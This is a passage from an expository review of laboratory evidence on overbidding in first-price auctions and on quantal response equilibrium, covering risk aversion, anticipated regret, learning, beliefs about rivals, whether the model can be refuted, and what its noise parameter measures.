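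The ceiling does not affect what a risk-neutral bidder bids. His best bid is halfway between 100 and his value, and because values never exceeded 500, he never wants to bid more than 300. With a value of 470, he bids 285 in both auctions. A risk-averse bidder with r = 0.5 and the same value bids about 347 with the higher ceiling but 300 with the lower one, because 300 is then certain to win.

A bidder with inverted-S weights does the opposite. When the ceiling is 300, he bids more because a slightly higher bid can turn a likely win into a certain one, and he gives certainty extra weight. When the ceiling is 500, a bid of 300 wins only half the time, and he bids less because small changes in middling chances matter little to him.

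Each person bid for six values under both ceilings. Allowing up to two exceptions per person, 43 people fitted the risk-averse pattern and 65 the inverted S, with 21 fitting both. Another 19 bid the same under both ceilings. The remaining 102 fitted neither theory, but most of them bid more when their value was higher, so they were not bidding at random. Many people bid less when the ceiling was low without going as high as 300, which neither theory predicts. Haruvy and colleagues suggest that the ceiling may have served as an anchor.

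They also measured each person's risk aversion through choices between lotteries, but it did not significantly predict any of the bidding patterns. Isaac and James likewise found that caution in one task did little to predict behavior in another. A single r fitted to such a group would average over people who bid for different reasons.

### Regret

Filiz and Ozbay (2006), in *Auctions with Anticipated Regret*, proposed that people overbid because they expect to regret losing an item they could have afforded. If so, bids should depend on what bidders expect to learn after the auction. Bidders who will learn the winning bid if they lose should bid more to avoid regretting a missed bargain, while those who will learn the second-highest bid if they win should bid less to avoid regretting that they paid too much.

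Filiz and Ozbay tested whether anticipated regret raises bids with 96 students at New York University, who bid once in groups of four. Each student entered bids for ten possible values, knowing in advance what they would learn afterwards. On average, the 28 students who would learn only whether they had won bid 79 per cent of their value, and the 32 who would learn the second-highest bid if they won bid 77 per cent. The 36 who would learn the winning bid if they lost bid 87 per cent, well above the risk-neutral prediction of 75 per cent. In the regret model, these last bids give an α of 1.23, which means that missing a dollar of profit mattered more to the students than earning one. In a model without regret, the same bids would imply a risk-aversion coefficient r of about 0.55.

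The students' expectations supported this account. Before learning the results, they rated the emotions they expected to feel on a scale from 1 to 9. Expected regret averaged 6.2 among those who might learn that they had lost an affordable item and 2.7 among those who might learn that they had overpaid. In the group that would learn the winning bid, students who expected more regret also bid somewhat more.

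Regret could also explain an older result that counts against risk aversion. In a third-price auction, where the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, risk aversion should lower bids, but John Kagel and Dan Levin (1993) found bids above the risk-neutral level. Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2010) showed in *Anticipated Loser Regret in Third Price Auctions* that anticipated regret over losing raises the equilibrium bid in that auction too.

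The original finding has not held up well. Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček (2015), in *Does feedback really matter in one-shot first-price auctions?*, tested it on 624 students in Prague. In one design, each student faced a computer whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. Other students faced one or three human rivals, and a group of 96 repeated Filiz and Ozbay's procedure exactly. The table shows the average bid as a percentage of value under each kind of feedback.

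| Experiment | Risk-neutral bid | Told only whether they won | Losers learn winning bid | Winners learn second bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and Ozbay, three human rivals | 75 | 79 | 88 | 77 |
| Katuščák and colleagues, computer rival | 50 | 71 | 69 | 71 |
| Katuščák and colleagues, one human rival | 50 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| Katuščák and colleagues, three human rivals | 75 | 76 | 79 | not run |
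| Katuščák and colleagues, exact repeat | 75 | 81 | 81 | not run |

In Prague, no difference between kinds of feedback was statistically significant. The tests with three human rivals had 96 students each, enough to give at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the original nine-point effect if it was real. Stakes were also higher than in New York. The Prague and New York students may have differed in some way that matters, but the effect did not appear in any subgroup Katuščák and colleagues examined, including students with experience of real auctions.

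These results make it unlikely that announcing what losers will learn changes how people bid in a single auction. Regret could still affect bids, because a bidder can imagine having missed a bargain without learning the winning bid. But regret that does not depend on feedback affects bids in the same way as a higher r, so these experiments cannot separate it from risk aversion.

### Bidders who adjust after each auction

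Feedback matters when people bid repeatedly. In Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten's theory of impulse balance, bidders react to the result of their last auction. A bidder who loses to a bid below his own value feels an impulse to bid higher, equal to the profit he missed. A bidder who wins feels an impulse to bid lower, equal to the gap between his bid and the second-highest bid. Bids settle where the two impulses balance on average.

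If two bidders have evenly spread values and both bid a fraction a of their value, the average upward impulse, from missed profit, is proportional to (1 − a)², and the average downward impulse, from overpayment, is proportional to a, with the same constant. If both counted equally, bids would settle where (1 − a)² = a, at about 38 per cent of value, which is below the Nash bid of half. For bids to settle at 65 per cent, as in Guarino's auctions, a dollar of missed profit must count about five times as much as a dollar of overpayment. So this theory, too, needs a second parameter, the weight on missed profits.

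Bidders who learn only the winning bid get clear evidence when they have bid too little but not when they have bid too much, so the theory also predicts that their bids will rise relative to those of bidders who see the losing bids as well. Ockenfels and Selten found this difference in every period except the first of their 2005 experiment. Mark Isaac and James Walker had found higher bids with less feedback 20 years earlier.

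Tibor Neugebauer and Selten tested the same idea in 2006 by having people bid against computerized rivals. As Katuščák and colleagues summarize the experiment, telling losers the winning bid raised bids in later rounds but not in the first, and feedback mattered more when there were more rivals. The idea also fits the results of Füllbrunn and Neugebauer's auctions, where bidders got no such feedback and overbidding mostly disappeared.

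Logit QRE predicts none of this, because its players have nothing to learn from the last auction or election. If λ rose with experience, bids would move towards the risk-averse Nash equilibrium under every kind of feedback, so a rising λ could not explain why bids drift apart when the feedback differs.

Learning in response to impulses can explain why overbidding grows or shrinks, but not why it is there at the start. In Ockenfels and Selten's auctions, bids were above the risk-neutral level in the first period, before bidders had anything to react to. The Prague students bid only once, and those with a single rival overbid heavily.

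Some kinds of information change bids only slightly. In Magdeburg, Kirchkamp and colleagues paid students for only one auction per round and showed them the results of either one auction or 50. Seeing 50 results lowered the average bid for a value of 100 from 92.0 to 88.5. It also reduced the overall distance from the Nash line by about a tenth, but this reduction was not statistically significant. Students changed their bids much less in the late rounds than in the early ones, so their bids had settled while they were still overbidding.

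### Wrong beliefs about rivals

Bidders who misjudge what their rivals will bid may overbid even if they respond optimally to the bids they expect. In level-k theories, level-0 players choose at random or by some simple rule, level-1 players respond as if their rivals were level-0, level-2 players respond as if their rivals were level-1, and so on. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri applied level-k theory to auctions in 2007.

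Level-k reasoning does not explain overbidding when private values are evenly spread. Suppose that level-0 bidders bid at random between $0 and $100. With n bidders, a level-1 bidder's best reply is to bid (n − 1)/n of her value, which is the Nash bid. The best reply to Nash bids is also the Nash bid, so level-2 bidders and every level above bid the same way. Most experimenters have used evenly spread values, so level-k reasoning cannot account for most of the known overbidding. It can explain overbidding when values are spread unevenly, because the best reply to random bids then differs from the Nash bid.

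Rezende suggests a subtler error, in which bidders infer rivals' behavior from a few past bids. If a bidder with one rival assumes that all bids between the lowest and the highest he has seen are equally likely, his best bid is usually halfway between his value and the lowest bid he has seen. The lowest bid in a small sample is nearly always higher than the lowest possible bid, so in equilibrium such bidders mostly overbid, although none is pessimistic by temperament. A bidder who has seen only bids above his value expects to lose, and Rezende assumes that he bids his full value. This would explain the one bid in twenty in Guarino's data that equals the bidder's value.

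Experiments that measure bidders' expectations give conflicting evidence on whether wrong beliefs cause overbidding. Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich reported in 2009 that subjects underestimated their chance of winning and overbid. When subjects received feedback on the accuracy of their predictions, they predicted better and overbid less. Armantier and Treich concluded that biased beliefs matter more than risk aversion. In 2011, Oliver Kirchkamp and Philipp Reiss measured expectations and bids together, and attributed the departures from equilibrium to bids that were not best replies to the bidders' expectations, rather than to wrong expectations.

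In the Prague experiment, some students bid against a computer whose bid they knew was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so a bid of 35 had a 35 per cent chance of winning. They did not have to predict a rival's strategy or work out an equilibrium, but they still bid about 70 per cent of their value, slightly more than students who faced another person. Wrong beliefs about a rival's strategy are therefore not necessary for overbidding, and they added little to it in Prague.

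Spite is not necessary for overbidding either, since bidders do not resent a computer's profit. Andreoni and colleagues found signs of spite in second-price auctions, where a bidder who is sure to lose can raise the price the winner pays. Of 40 subjects, 24 said they had bid above their value, and half of these said they had done so to reduce the winners' earnings. In a first-price auction, a losing bid does not affect the price, so spite gives bidders less reason to overbid.

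The computer auction is also an unusually clean test of noise, because students could not bid above their value, and bidding too high or too low by the same amount reduced expected earnings equally. Noise alone therefore gives an average bid of exactly half of value at every λ, not the 70 per cent observed. Risk aversion can produce that average with an r of about 0.57.

But the same r does not fit bids when the number of rivals changes. With four bidders, r = 0.57 implies bids of 87 per cent of value, whereas students from the same pool bid between 76 and 81 per cent. In a model without noise, their bids imply an r between about 0 and 0.3.

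Noise narrows this gap, because random errors pull bids down further when the best bid is close to one's full value. Under the power rule that Goeree and colleagues used, with bids between zero and one's value, the average bid as a share of value is

(λ(n − 1) + 1) / (λ(n − r) + 2).

This calculation is exact for the computer rival and a rough approximation for human ones. With λ = 2 and r = 0.8, it gives 68 per cent for two bidders and 83 per cent for four. Combining noise with risk aversion therefore comes closer to both experiments than risk aversion alone, but only if bidders are very risk-averse and make errors so large that their bids for the same value have a standard deviation of about a fifth of that value.

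### Noise and wrong beliefs in a common-value auction

Beliefs matter more when the item's value depends on what rivals know. In common-value auctions, the winner is often the person who overestimated the item most. People who ignore this lose money, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Kagel describes auctions in which inexperienced bidders lost $2.57 on average, although equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90.

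Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, studied a simple auction with two bidders. Each sees a private signal, a whole number from 0 to 10, and the item is worth the higher of the two signals to both. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. In the only symmetric Nash equilibrium, both bid their own signal.

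Against a rival who bids his signal, every bid at or above one's own signal earns the same on average, because the winner pays the rival's signal, which can never exceed the value of the item. Bidding below one's own signal can mean missing a profit. Errors are therefore mostly overbids, and when both players overbid, the winner can lose money. If the signals are 2 and 3 and the bids are 6 and 8, the winner pays 6 for an item worth 3.

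The 46 students at the California Institute of Technology did overbid, mostly when their signals were low. For signals below 5, the median bid was between about 3 and 5 and hardly rose with the signal. For higher signals, it was slightly above the signal. Logit QRE produces the same pattern of bids.

Camerer and colleagues then asked whether wrong beliefs improve the fit. They considered "cursed" bidders, who partly ignore the link between a rival's bid and a rival's signal, and level-k bidders. They estimated each version with one λ for everyone and with a separate λ for each person. The table gives each version's negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Random bidding scores 1,799, and a perfect description of the observed frequencies would score 914.5.

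| Beliefs | One λ for everyone | A separate λ for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (logit QRE) | 1,447.8 | 1,317.6 |
| Cursed | 1,440.4 | 1,289.7 |
| Level-k | 1,346.3 | 1,280.9 |

Letting people differ in precision improves the fit of logit QRE by 130 points. Adding level-k beliefs improves it by about 100 points when everyone shares a single λ, but by only 37 when λ varies between people. Differences in beliefs and differences in precision therefore explain much of the same variation. The estimated degree of cursedness was small, at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 means completely ignoring the link between other people's bids and their private information. Camerer and colleagues could not determine which of the three kinds of beliefs best described 31 of the 46 people.

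The second phase was a stricter test, in which each student bid against a computer that copied the student's own earlier bids. Asen Ivanov, Dan Levin and Muriel Niederle had used this design in 2010 and found that people overbid as much as before, although they now knew exactly how their rival would bid. They took this as evidence against theories that attribute overbidding to wrong beliefs, but their argument assumes that people reply to their beliefs without error. Someone who bid his signal in the first phase faces a rival who does the same, so he can overbid without earning less. Someone who bid erratically has shown a low λ and will probably bid erratically again. Camerer and colleagues used each student's λ from the first phase to forecast the second. For 36 of the 46 students, these forecasts were far better than those of a model in which people replied almost perfectly.

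They also fitted the models to Ivanov and colleagues' own data, in which overbidding was much more extreme. More than a quarter of the 108 subjects bid $100 or more at least once for an item that could not be worth more than $10, and some bid $1 million. When the models used one λ for everyone, the estimate was exactly zero, which amounts to random choice. With a separate λ for each person, the model's fit was 56 per cent of the way from random bidding to a perfect description, about the same as the 54 per cent for the Caltech students.

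## What the fitted precision means and whether the model can be refuted

Camerer and colleagues found that QRE can fit both moderate and million-dollar bids, but a model is informative only if some behavior would contradict it. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE in its most general form is consistent with any behavior, but the versions researchers use are more restrictive.

### Shocks that can explain anything

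General QRE allows payoff shocks from any distribution with mean zero. Goeree and colleagues show how permissive this is with an example in which one person chooses between an option that pays 1 and an option that pays 2. The better option has no shock. The worse option has a shock of 2 with probability p and otherwise a shock of −2p/(1 − p), so its average shock is zero. The person takes the worse option when its shock is positive, because it is then worth 3, and otherwise takes the better option, because the worse one is then worth less than 1. The probability of choosing the worse option is therefore p, which can be any number below 1. If p is 90 per cent, the worse option is worth 3 nine times in ten and −17 the tenth time.

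Requiring both shocks to have the same distribution does not help if they can depend on each other. Suppose that each shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, and that the worse option's shock equals the other shock plus 2, less 20 if the sum is above 10. The worse option's shock is then 2 higher 90 per cent of the time, so the person again chooses the worse option 90 per cent of the time.

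The same constructions work in a game. Given the others' choice probabilities, each of a player's options has a fixed expected payoff, so a theorist can choose a shock distribution for each player separately that reproduces that player's choice probabilities. Everyone then responds to the true probabilities, so the result is a QRE. Haile and colleagues' theorem covers every game with finitely many players and options, and every pattern of behavior in which each option has positive probability.

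With such freedom, the model could explain high turnout even in a huge electorate. Suppose a voter's cost of voting is 0.275, the average in Levine and Palfrey's experiment, and she receives a shock of 0.4 in favor of voting in 85 per cent of elections and a shock of −2.27 in the rest. She votes 85 per cent of the time, about the turnout in the 2014 Scottish referendum, although the shocks average zero. She usually acts as if she had a sense of duty and occasionally as if she loathed voting.

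Haile and colleagues used the theorem to argue that a good fit in a single game is uninformative, however many times people play it, unless the researcher has limited the possible shocks beforehand. They did not mean the theorem as an objection to QRE.

### What regular QRE rules out

Almost all applied work does limit the shocks, by assuming that they are independent draws from one distribution. Neither of two options is then more likely to have the larger shock, so people choose the worse option less than half the time. Goeree and colleagues wrote their 2005 paper in response to an early draft of the theorem. It sets aside the question of where the noise comes from and imposes four conditions on the choice rule itself:

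- **Interiority:** every option has some chance.
- **Continuity:** a small change in payoffs never makes the probabilities jump.
- **Responsiveness:** an option becomes more likely if its payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same.
- **Monotonicity:** an option with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

A regular QRE is an equilibrium in which every player's choice rule meets these conditions. The logit rule meets them, and so does the power rule when payoffs are positive.

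Goeree and colleagues work out what the conditions rule out in a game where one player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The row player gets 9 for Up and Left, 1 for Down and Right, and −1 otherwise. The column player gets −1 when the row player gets 9 or 1, and 1 otherwise. Up is better for the row player when the column player chooses Left more than a sixth of the time, and Left is better for the column player when the row player chooses Up less than half the time.

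If the row player chose Up less than half the time, the column player would choose Left more than half the time. Up would then be the better option, so the row player would choose it more than half the time, which is a contradiction. Up must therefore have a probability of at least one half, and Left a probability between one sixth and one half. Only a sixth of all possible combinations of the two probabilities satisfy these conditions. The model also predicts that raising the payoff of 9 makes Up more common, whereas in Nash equilibrium the probability of Up stays at one half. Laboratory players do choose Up more often when it pays more.

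Regular QRE becomes more restrictive as the number of options grows, because each player's choice probabilities must rank the options in the same order as their payoffs. According to Goeree and colleagues, it allows at most one in 24 of the possible outcomes when each player has four options.

In some games, however, even the logit rule excludes few outcomes. Haile and colleagues give the example of a game with three options per player that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted in 1995. Above a certain λ, players almost never choose one option, and varying λ can produce nearly any split between the other two in which the Nash option is more common. A close fit in that game is therefore weak evidence for the logit rule. Haile and colleagues advise researchers to compute the full range of outcomes a model allows before judging how well it fits.

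The assumption of identical, independent shocks can also fail in ordinary ways. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the worst one has a shock with a standard deviation of about 3 while the others have almost none. People would choose the worst option about a quarter of the time and the middle one hardly ever, which violates monotonicity. In 2005 Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

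Gérard Debreu raised a different problem in 1960, which concerns options that closely resemble each other. The logit rule gives every option its own independent shock, so the predictions depend on what the modeller counts as one option. If voting in the morning and voting in the afternoon were separate options, someone indifferent between voting and staying home would vote two thirds of the time instead of half. In the large-electorate limit with λ = 7 and costs up to 0.55, predicted turnout would rise from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent. Independent shocks for two visits to the same polling station are implausible, but the example shows that the ceiling of one half on turnout depends partly on how the modeller describes the choice.

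### Behavior that contradicts noise alone

Earlier experiments on both puzzles include results that could have contradicted logit QRE. The table applies when players care only about their expected money and voters in both parties draw their costs from the same distribution.

| Behavior that would contradict the model | Observed? |
|---|---|
| Turnout above one half, although the best cutoff is below the middle of the cost range | Yes: 59 per cent among Kuo and Wang's smaller party in toss-ups |
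| The larger party turns out at a higher rate in a lopsided election | Yes: Faravelli and colleagues, with 300 voters |
| People become more likely to vote as they expect their side to win by more | Yes: Agranov and colleagues |
| The average bid is above one half of value when bidding too high and too low cost the same | Yes: about 70 per cent of value against a computer in Prague |
| Overbidding is less common where it costs less | No: Goeree and colleagues found it more common there |

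The Prague result is the clearest evidence against the model, because it contradicts every regular QRE, not only the logit version. Continuity and monotonicity imply that options with the same expected payoff are chosen with the same probability, so bids of 30 and 70 per cent of value should have been equally common.

Kuo and Wang's turnout result is less decisive. If the shocks are independent and come from one distribution, a mistaken vote is exactly as likely as a mistaken abstention that loses the same payoff. Regular QRE requires only that each kind of mistake happen less than half the time. A choice rule that made mistaken votes more common could produce turnout of 59 per cent, but that would amount to assuming that people lean towards voting.

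In each of these cases, the results refute the combination of QRE with payoffs measured purely in money. Researchers have repaired it by changing the payoffs. They added risk aversion for bidders, an underdog's pleasure in winning for Kuo and Wang's voters, and pleasure in having backed the winner for Faravelli and colleagues' voters. If researchers added a new motive for every anomaly, the model could again fit anything. A repair counts as evidence only if the same motive, with the same strength, also fits a treatment other than the one that prompted it. The risk parameter passed such a test in Goeree and colleagues' two auction treatments, but it fit less well when the number of bidders changed.

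### What a fitted λ measures

Because λ depends on the units of payoff, similar estimates can be misleading. Levine and Palfrey's λ was 7. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) estimated 6.67 from a version of matching pennies, and Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, obtained 7.5 from another. But each estimate measures payoffs in units of the gap between a high and a low payoff in that experiment. In Hoelzemann and colleagues' experiment that gap was €40, so λ was about 0.19 per euro. Someone with this λ would choose €1 over nothing only 55 per cent of the time, which is implausibly low. If the similarity of the three estimates is more than a coincidence, it suggests that noise grows with the stakes rather than that people share a fixed λ in money.

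A single λ also hides differences between people. Suppose that half of a group has a λ of 2 and the other half a λ of 20. When one option is better by 0.1, 72 per cent of the group choose it, and when it is better by 0.5, 87 per cent do. Fitting one λ to everybody would give about 9 for the small difference and less than 4 for the large one. The group would seem to become more careless as the difference between the options grew, although nobody's λ had changed. Russell Golman proved in 2011 that a group of logit players with different values of λ does not behave like any single logit player.

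Motives that the model leaves out also affect the estimate of λ. Unexplained excess turnout, for example, pulled Merlo and Palfrey's estimate below Levine and Palfrey's. Omitted influences can be as trivial as screen position. Hoelzemann and colleagues' participants favored whichever option appeared at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more than it did. A logit model assumes shocks that favor neither option, so it treats the extra choices as noise.

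Haile and colleagues note that in several studies the best-fitting noise level changes as players gain experience, as it did in Ochs's experiment. A rising λ conveniently describes learning, but nothing in the model makes λ rise, so the model cannot predict how fast people will learn or whether they will stop.

### Does one λ carry over?

If λ measured something stable, a value estimated in one setting would predict behavior in another. The evidence is mixed even within one type of game. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber found in 2000 that one λ for both players did not fit a set of asymmetric games with two options per player, and they proposed a separate λ for each player. In Goeree and colleagues' auctions, the estimates for the two treatments were similar, but Haile and colleagues point out that a formal test rejected the hypothesis of one fixed noise distribution.

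The best case for applying a λ estimated in one game to another comes from an experiment on price competition by Monica Capra and colleagues. Two sellers each name a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sells one unit, while the other must match that price and sells only a fraction of a unit. A seller always gains by undercutting the rival, so the Nash price is 60 whatever the fraction. Capra and colleagues had already estimated a λ of 0.12 from a different game with students from the same pool.

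| Sales of the dearer seller | Nash price | Logit QRE price, λ = 0.12 | Observed average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 units | 60 | 128 | 121 |
| 0.2 units | 60 | 78 | 69 |

Logit QRE explains why one market stayed far from the Nash price while the other came close to it, even though nobody adjusted λ to fit these prices. Noise in this game not only scatters prices around the Nash level but also raises them together, because a seller loses less by charging more when rivals sometimes do the same.

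Goeree and colleagues also use a λ of 0.4 for two games that Russell Cooper and colleagues ran. It predicts about 22 per cent cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where the observed rate was 20 to 25 per cent. In a coordination game, it predicts that one of the options is chosen about 39 per cent of the time, and the observed rate was 37 per cent. But they warn that there is no general reason to expect a λ from one experiment to work in another with different participants and payment rules. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong found in 2004 that one fixed noise distribution predicted poorly across the various games they analysed. Like Timothy Cason and Stanley Reynolds, they suspected that the amount of noise depends on the size of the payoffs.

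McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 centipede game shows this dependence. Two players take turns either taking the larger of two sums, which ends the game, or passing, which doubles both sums and lets the other player take the larger one. The player who moves last doesn't have to guess what the other will do.

| Version | Taking at the last turn pays | Passing pays | Share who took | λ per dollar (logit) | λ (power rule) |
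|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns | $3.20 | $1.60 | 75% | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 6 turns | $12.80 | $6.40 | 85% | 0.27 | 2.5 |

The logit λ from the shorter version predicts that about 99 per cent of players would take the money in the longer one. The power rule, under which only the ratio of the payoffs matters, predicts 75 per cent in both. The observed share in the longer version was 85 per cent, somewhat closer to the power rule's prediction. However, a player who passed at the last turn also gave the other player much more, $6.40 instead of 80 cents in the shorter version. Some of these "errors" may have been gifts, in which case the values of λ in the table partly measure generosity.

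Experiments with larger stakes also favor noise that grows with payoffs. Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised payoffs from several dollars to several hundred and found that choices did not become less variable. Smith and Walker multiplied bidders' stakes by up to 20, and the bids hardly changed. Goeree and colleagues explain the intuition: a 25-cent error is unlikely when people choose between pennies but common when they choose between hundreds of dollars.

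The extrapolation from the laboratory to mass elections depends entirely on λC, the cost of voting relative to the noise. If noise grows in proportion to the stakes, λC could be about the same for a trip to a polling station as for a few points in the laboratory, and the limit of 17.5 per cent would be a reasonable guess. If noise were a fixed sum of money, real voting costs would be much larger than the noise and almost nobody would vote by mistake. The evidence on stakes points towards the proportional case, but it comes from auctions, lotteries and bargaining-like games, not elections.

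### Tests of the quantal response hypothesis

Haile and colleagues proposed testing QRE by comparing several games, assuming that the shocks have the same distribution in every game. In one of their tests, an option is removed, and a noisy player should then choose each remaining option at least as often as before. In most games the opponents would also react to the change, so Haile and colleagues suggest games in which one player moves first and loses an option, while the second player's reply to each remaining move stays the same.

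Another approach keeps the options fixed and varies the payoffs. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) uses it to test QRE without assuming a particular shock distribution. The test compares two games by multiplying the change in each option's expected payoff by the change in its probability, then adding up the results. Under QRE the sum cannot be negative, because people must shift on balance towards options that have improved. Similar inequalities apply to longer chains of games. With only two options, the inequalities require that people choose an option more often in games where its advantage is larger.

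Melo and colleagues applied the test to matching-pennies games with varied payoffs. They rejected QRE for the pooled data but could not reject it for more than half of the individual participants. The test assumes that people are risk neutral, that their shocks do not depend on the payoffs, and that they play the same equilibrium throughout, so a rejection could mean that one of these assumptions is wrong.

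Hoelzemann and colleagues dropped the assumption of risk neutrality and left both the utility function and the shock distribution open. They simulated players who followed QRE exactly, then analysed the data using the wrong utility function or the wrong shock distribution. A test that should have rejected QRE 5 per cent of the time sometimes rejected it more than 90 per cent of the time. Some earlier rejections may therefore have been mistaken.

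They then ran an experiment in which 100 students in Vienna each played 200 matching-pennies games, with payoffs that changed every round. They rejected QRE for the group as a whole under every set of assumptions. But once they let the shape of the shock distribution vary, the model's fit was more than 90 per cent of the way from random choice to the best achievable description of the data. With 10,000 choices per role, the sample is large enough to reveal small errors in a model that is nearly right.

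| What the researchers assumed | Participants for whom they rejected quantal response |
|---|---|
| Risk neutrality and logit errors | 70% |
| Only one of the two | about 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

The last figure is probably a little too high, because with 200 choices per person the test rejects quantal response too often when it is true. Very small and very large estimated errors were more common than the logit rule implies, and moderate ones were rarer, as happens in a group whose members differ in λ.

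With logit errors, Hoelzemann and colleagues could also decisively reject risk neutrality. With a flexible error distribution, a curved utility function fitted hardly better than a straight one, and people appeared risk neutral except at payoffs above about €40. In 2003, after rejecting QRE with identical, independent shocks, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had added a risk parameter to explain similar games. Such a parameter may therefore partly reflect an error distribution of the wrong shape. This does not carry over directly to first-price auctions, where bids respond to changes in risk that do not change the noise, but it is another reason to doubt that an r estimated from auctions measures a general attitude to risk.

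QRE also assumes that players' beliefs are correct. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2020) asked people several times what they expected their opponents to do in the same game, without giving them feedback in between. Most people's answers varied, and Friedman and Ward argue that neither learning nor inaccurate reporting can explain this. Noise in beliefs and noise in actions both helped explain behavior, but people systematically violated the conditions that define models with either kind of noise.

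### Successor models

Several theorists have tried to replace the free parameter λ with something less arbitrary. In Evan Friedman's endogenous QRE, published in 2020, players first choose how precise to be, at a cost, and then play a logit QRE with that precision. Precision is therefore a result of the game instead of a number the researcher picks. The model implies that people take more care when more is at stake, which is hard to reconcile with bids that barely changed when the stakes rose twentyfold.

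In *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* (2022), Friedman and Felix Mauersberger add symmetry across players and actions to the four conditions of regular QRE. The resulting model allows more behavior than the logit rule and less than regular QRE, and researchers can use it without estimating λ.

M equilibrium, proposed by Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis in 2021, also drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. People must still choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, but their beliefs may be wrong as long as they rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would. This still would not explain the behavior of Duffy and Tavits's voters. Their votes were decisive too rarely to be worth the cost, but most of them overestimated the chance of being decisive by enough to make voting seem the better choice. Nor would it explain why the Prague students bid too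 much, since they knew exactly how the computer would bid.
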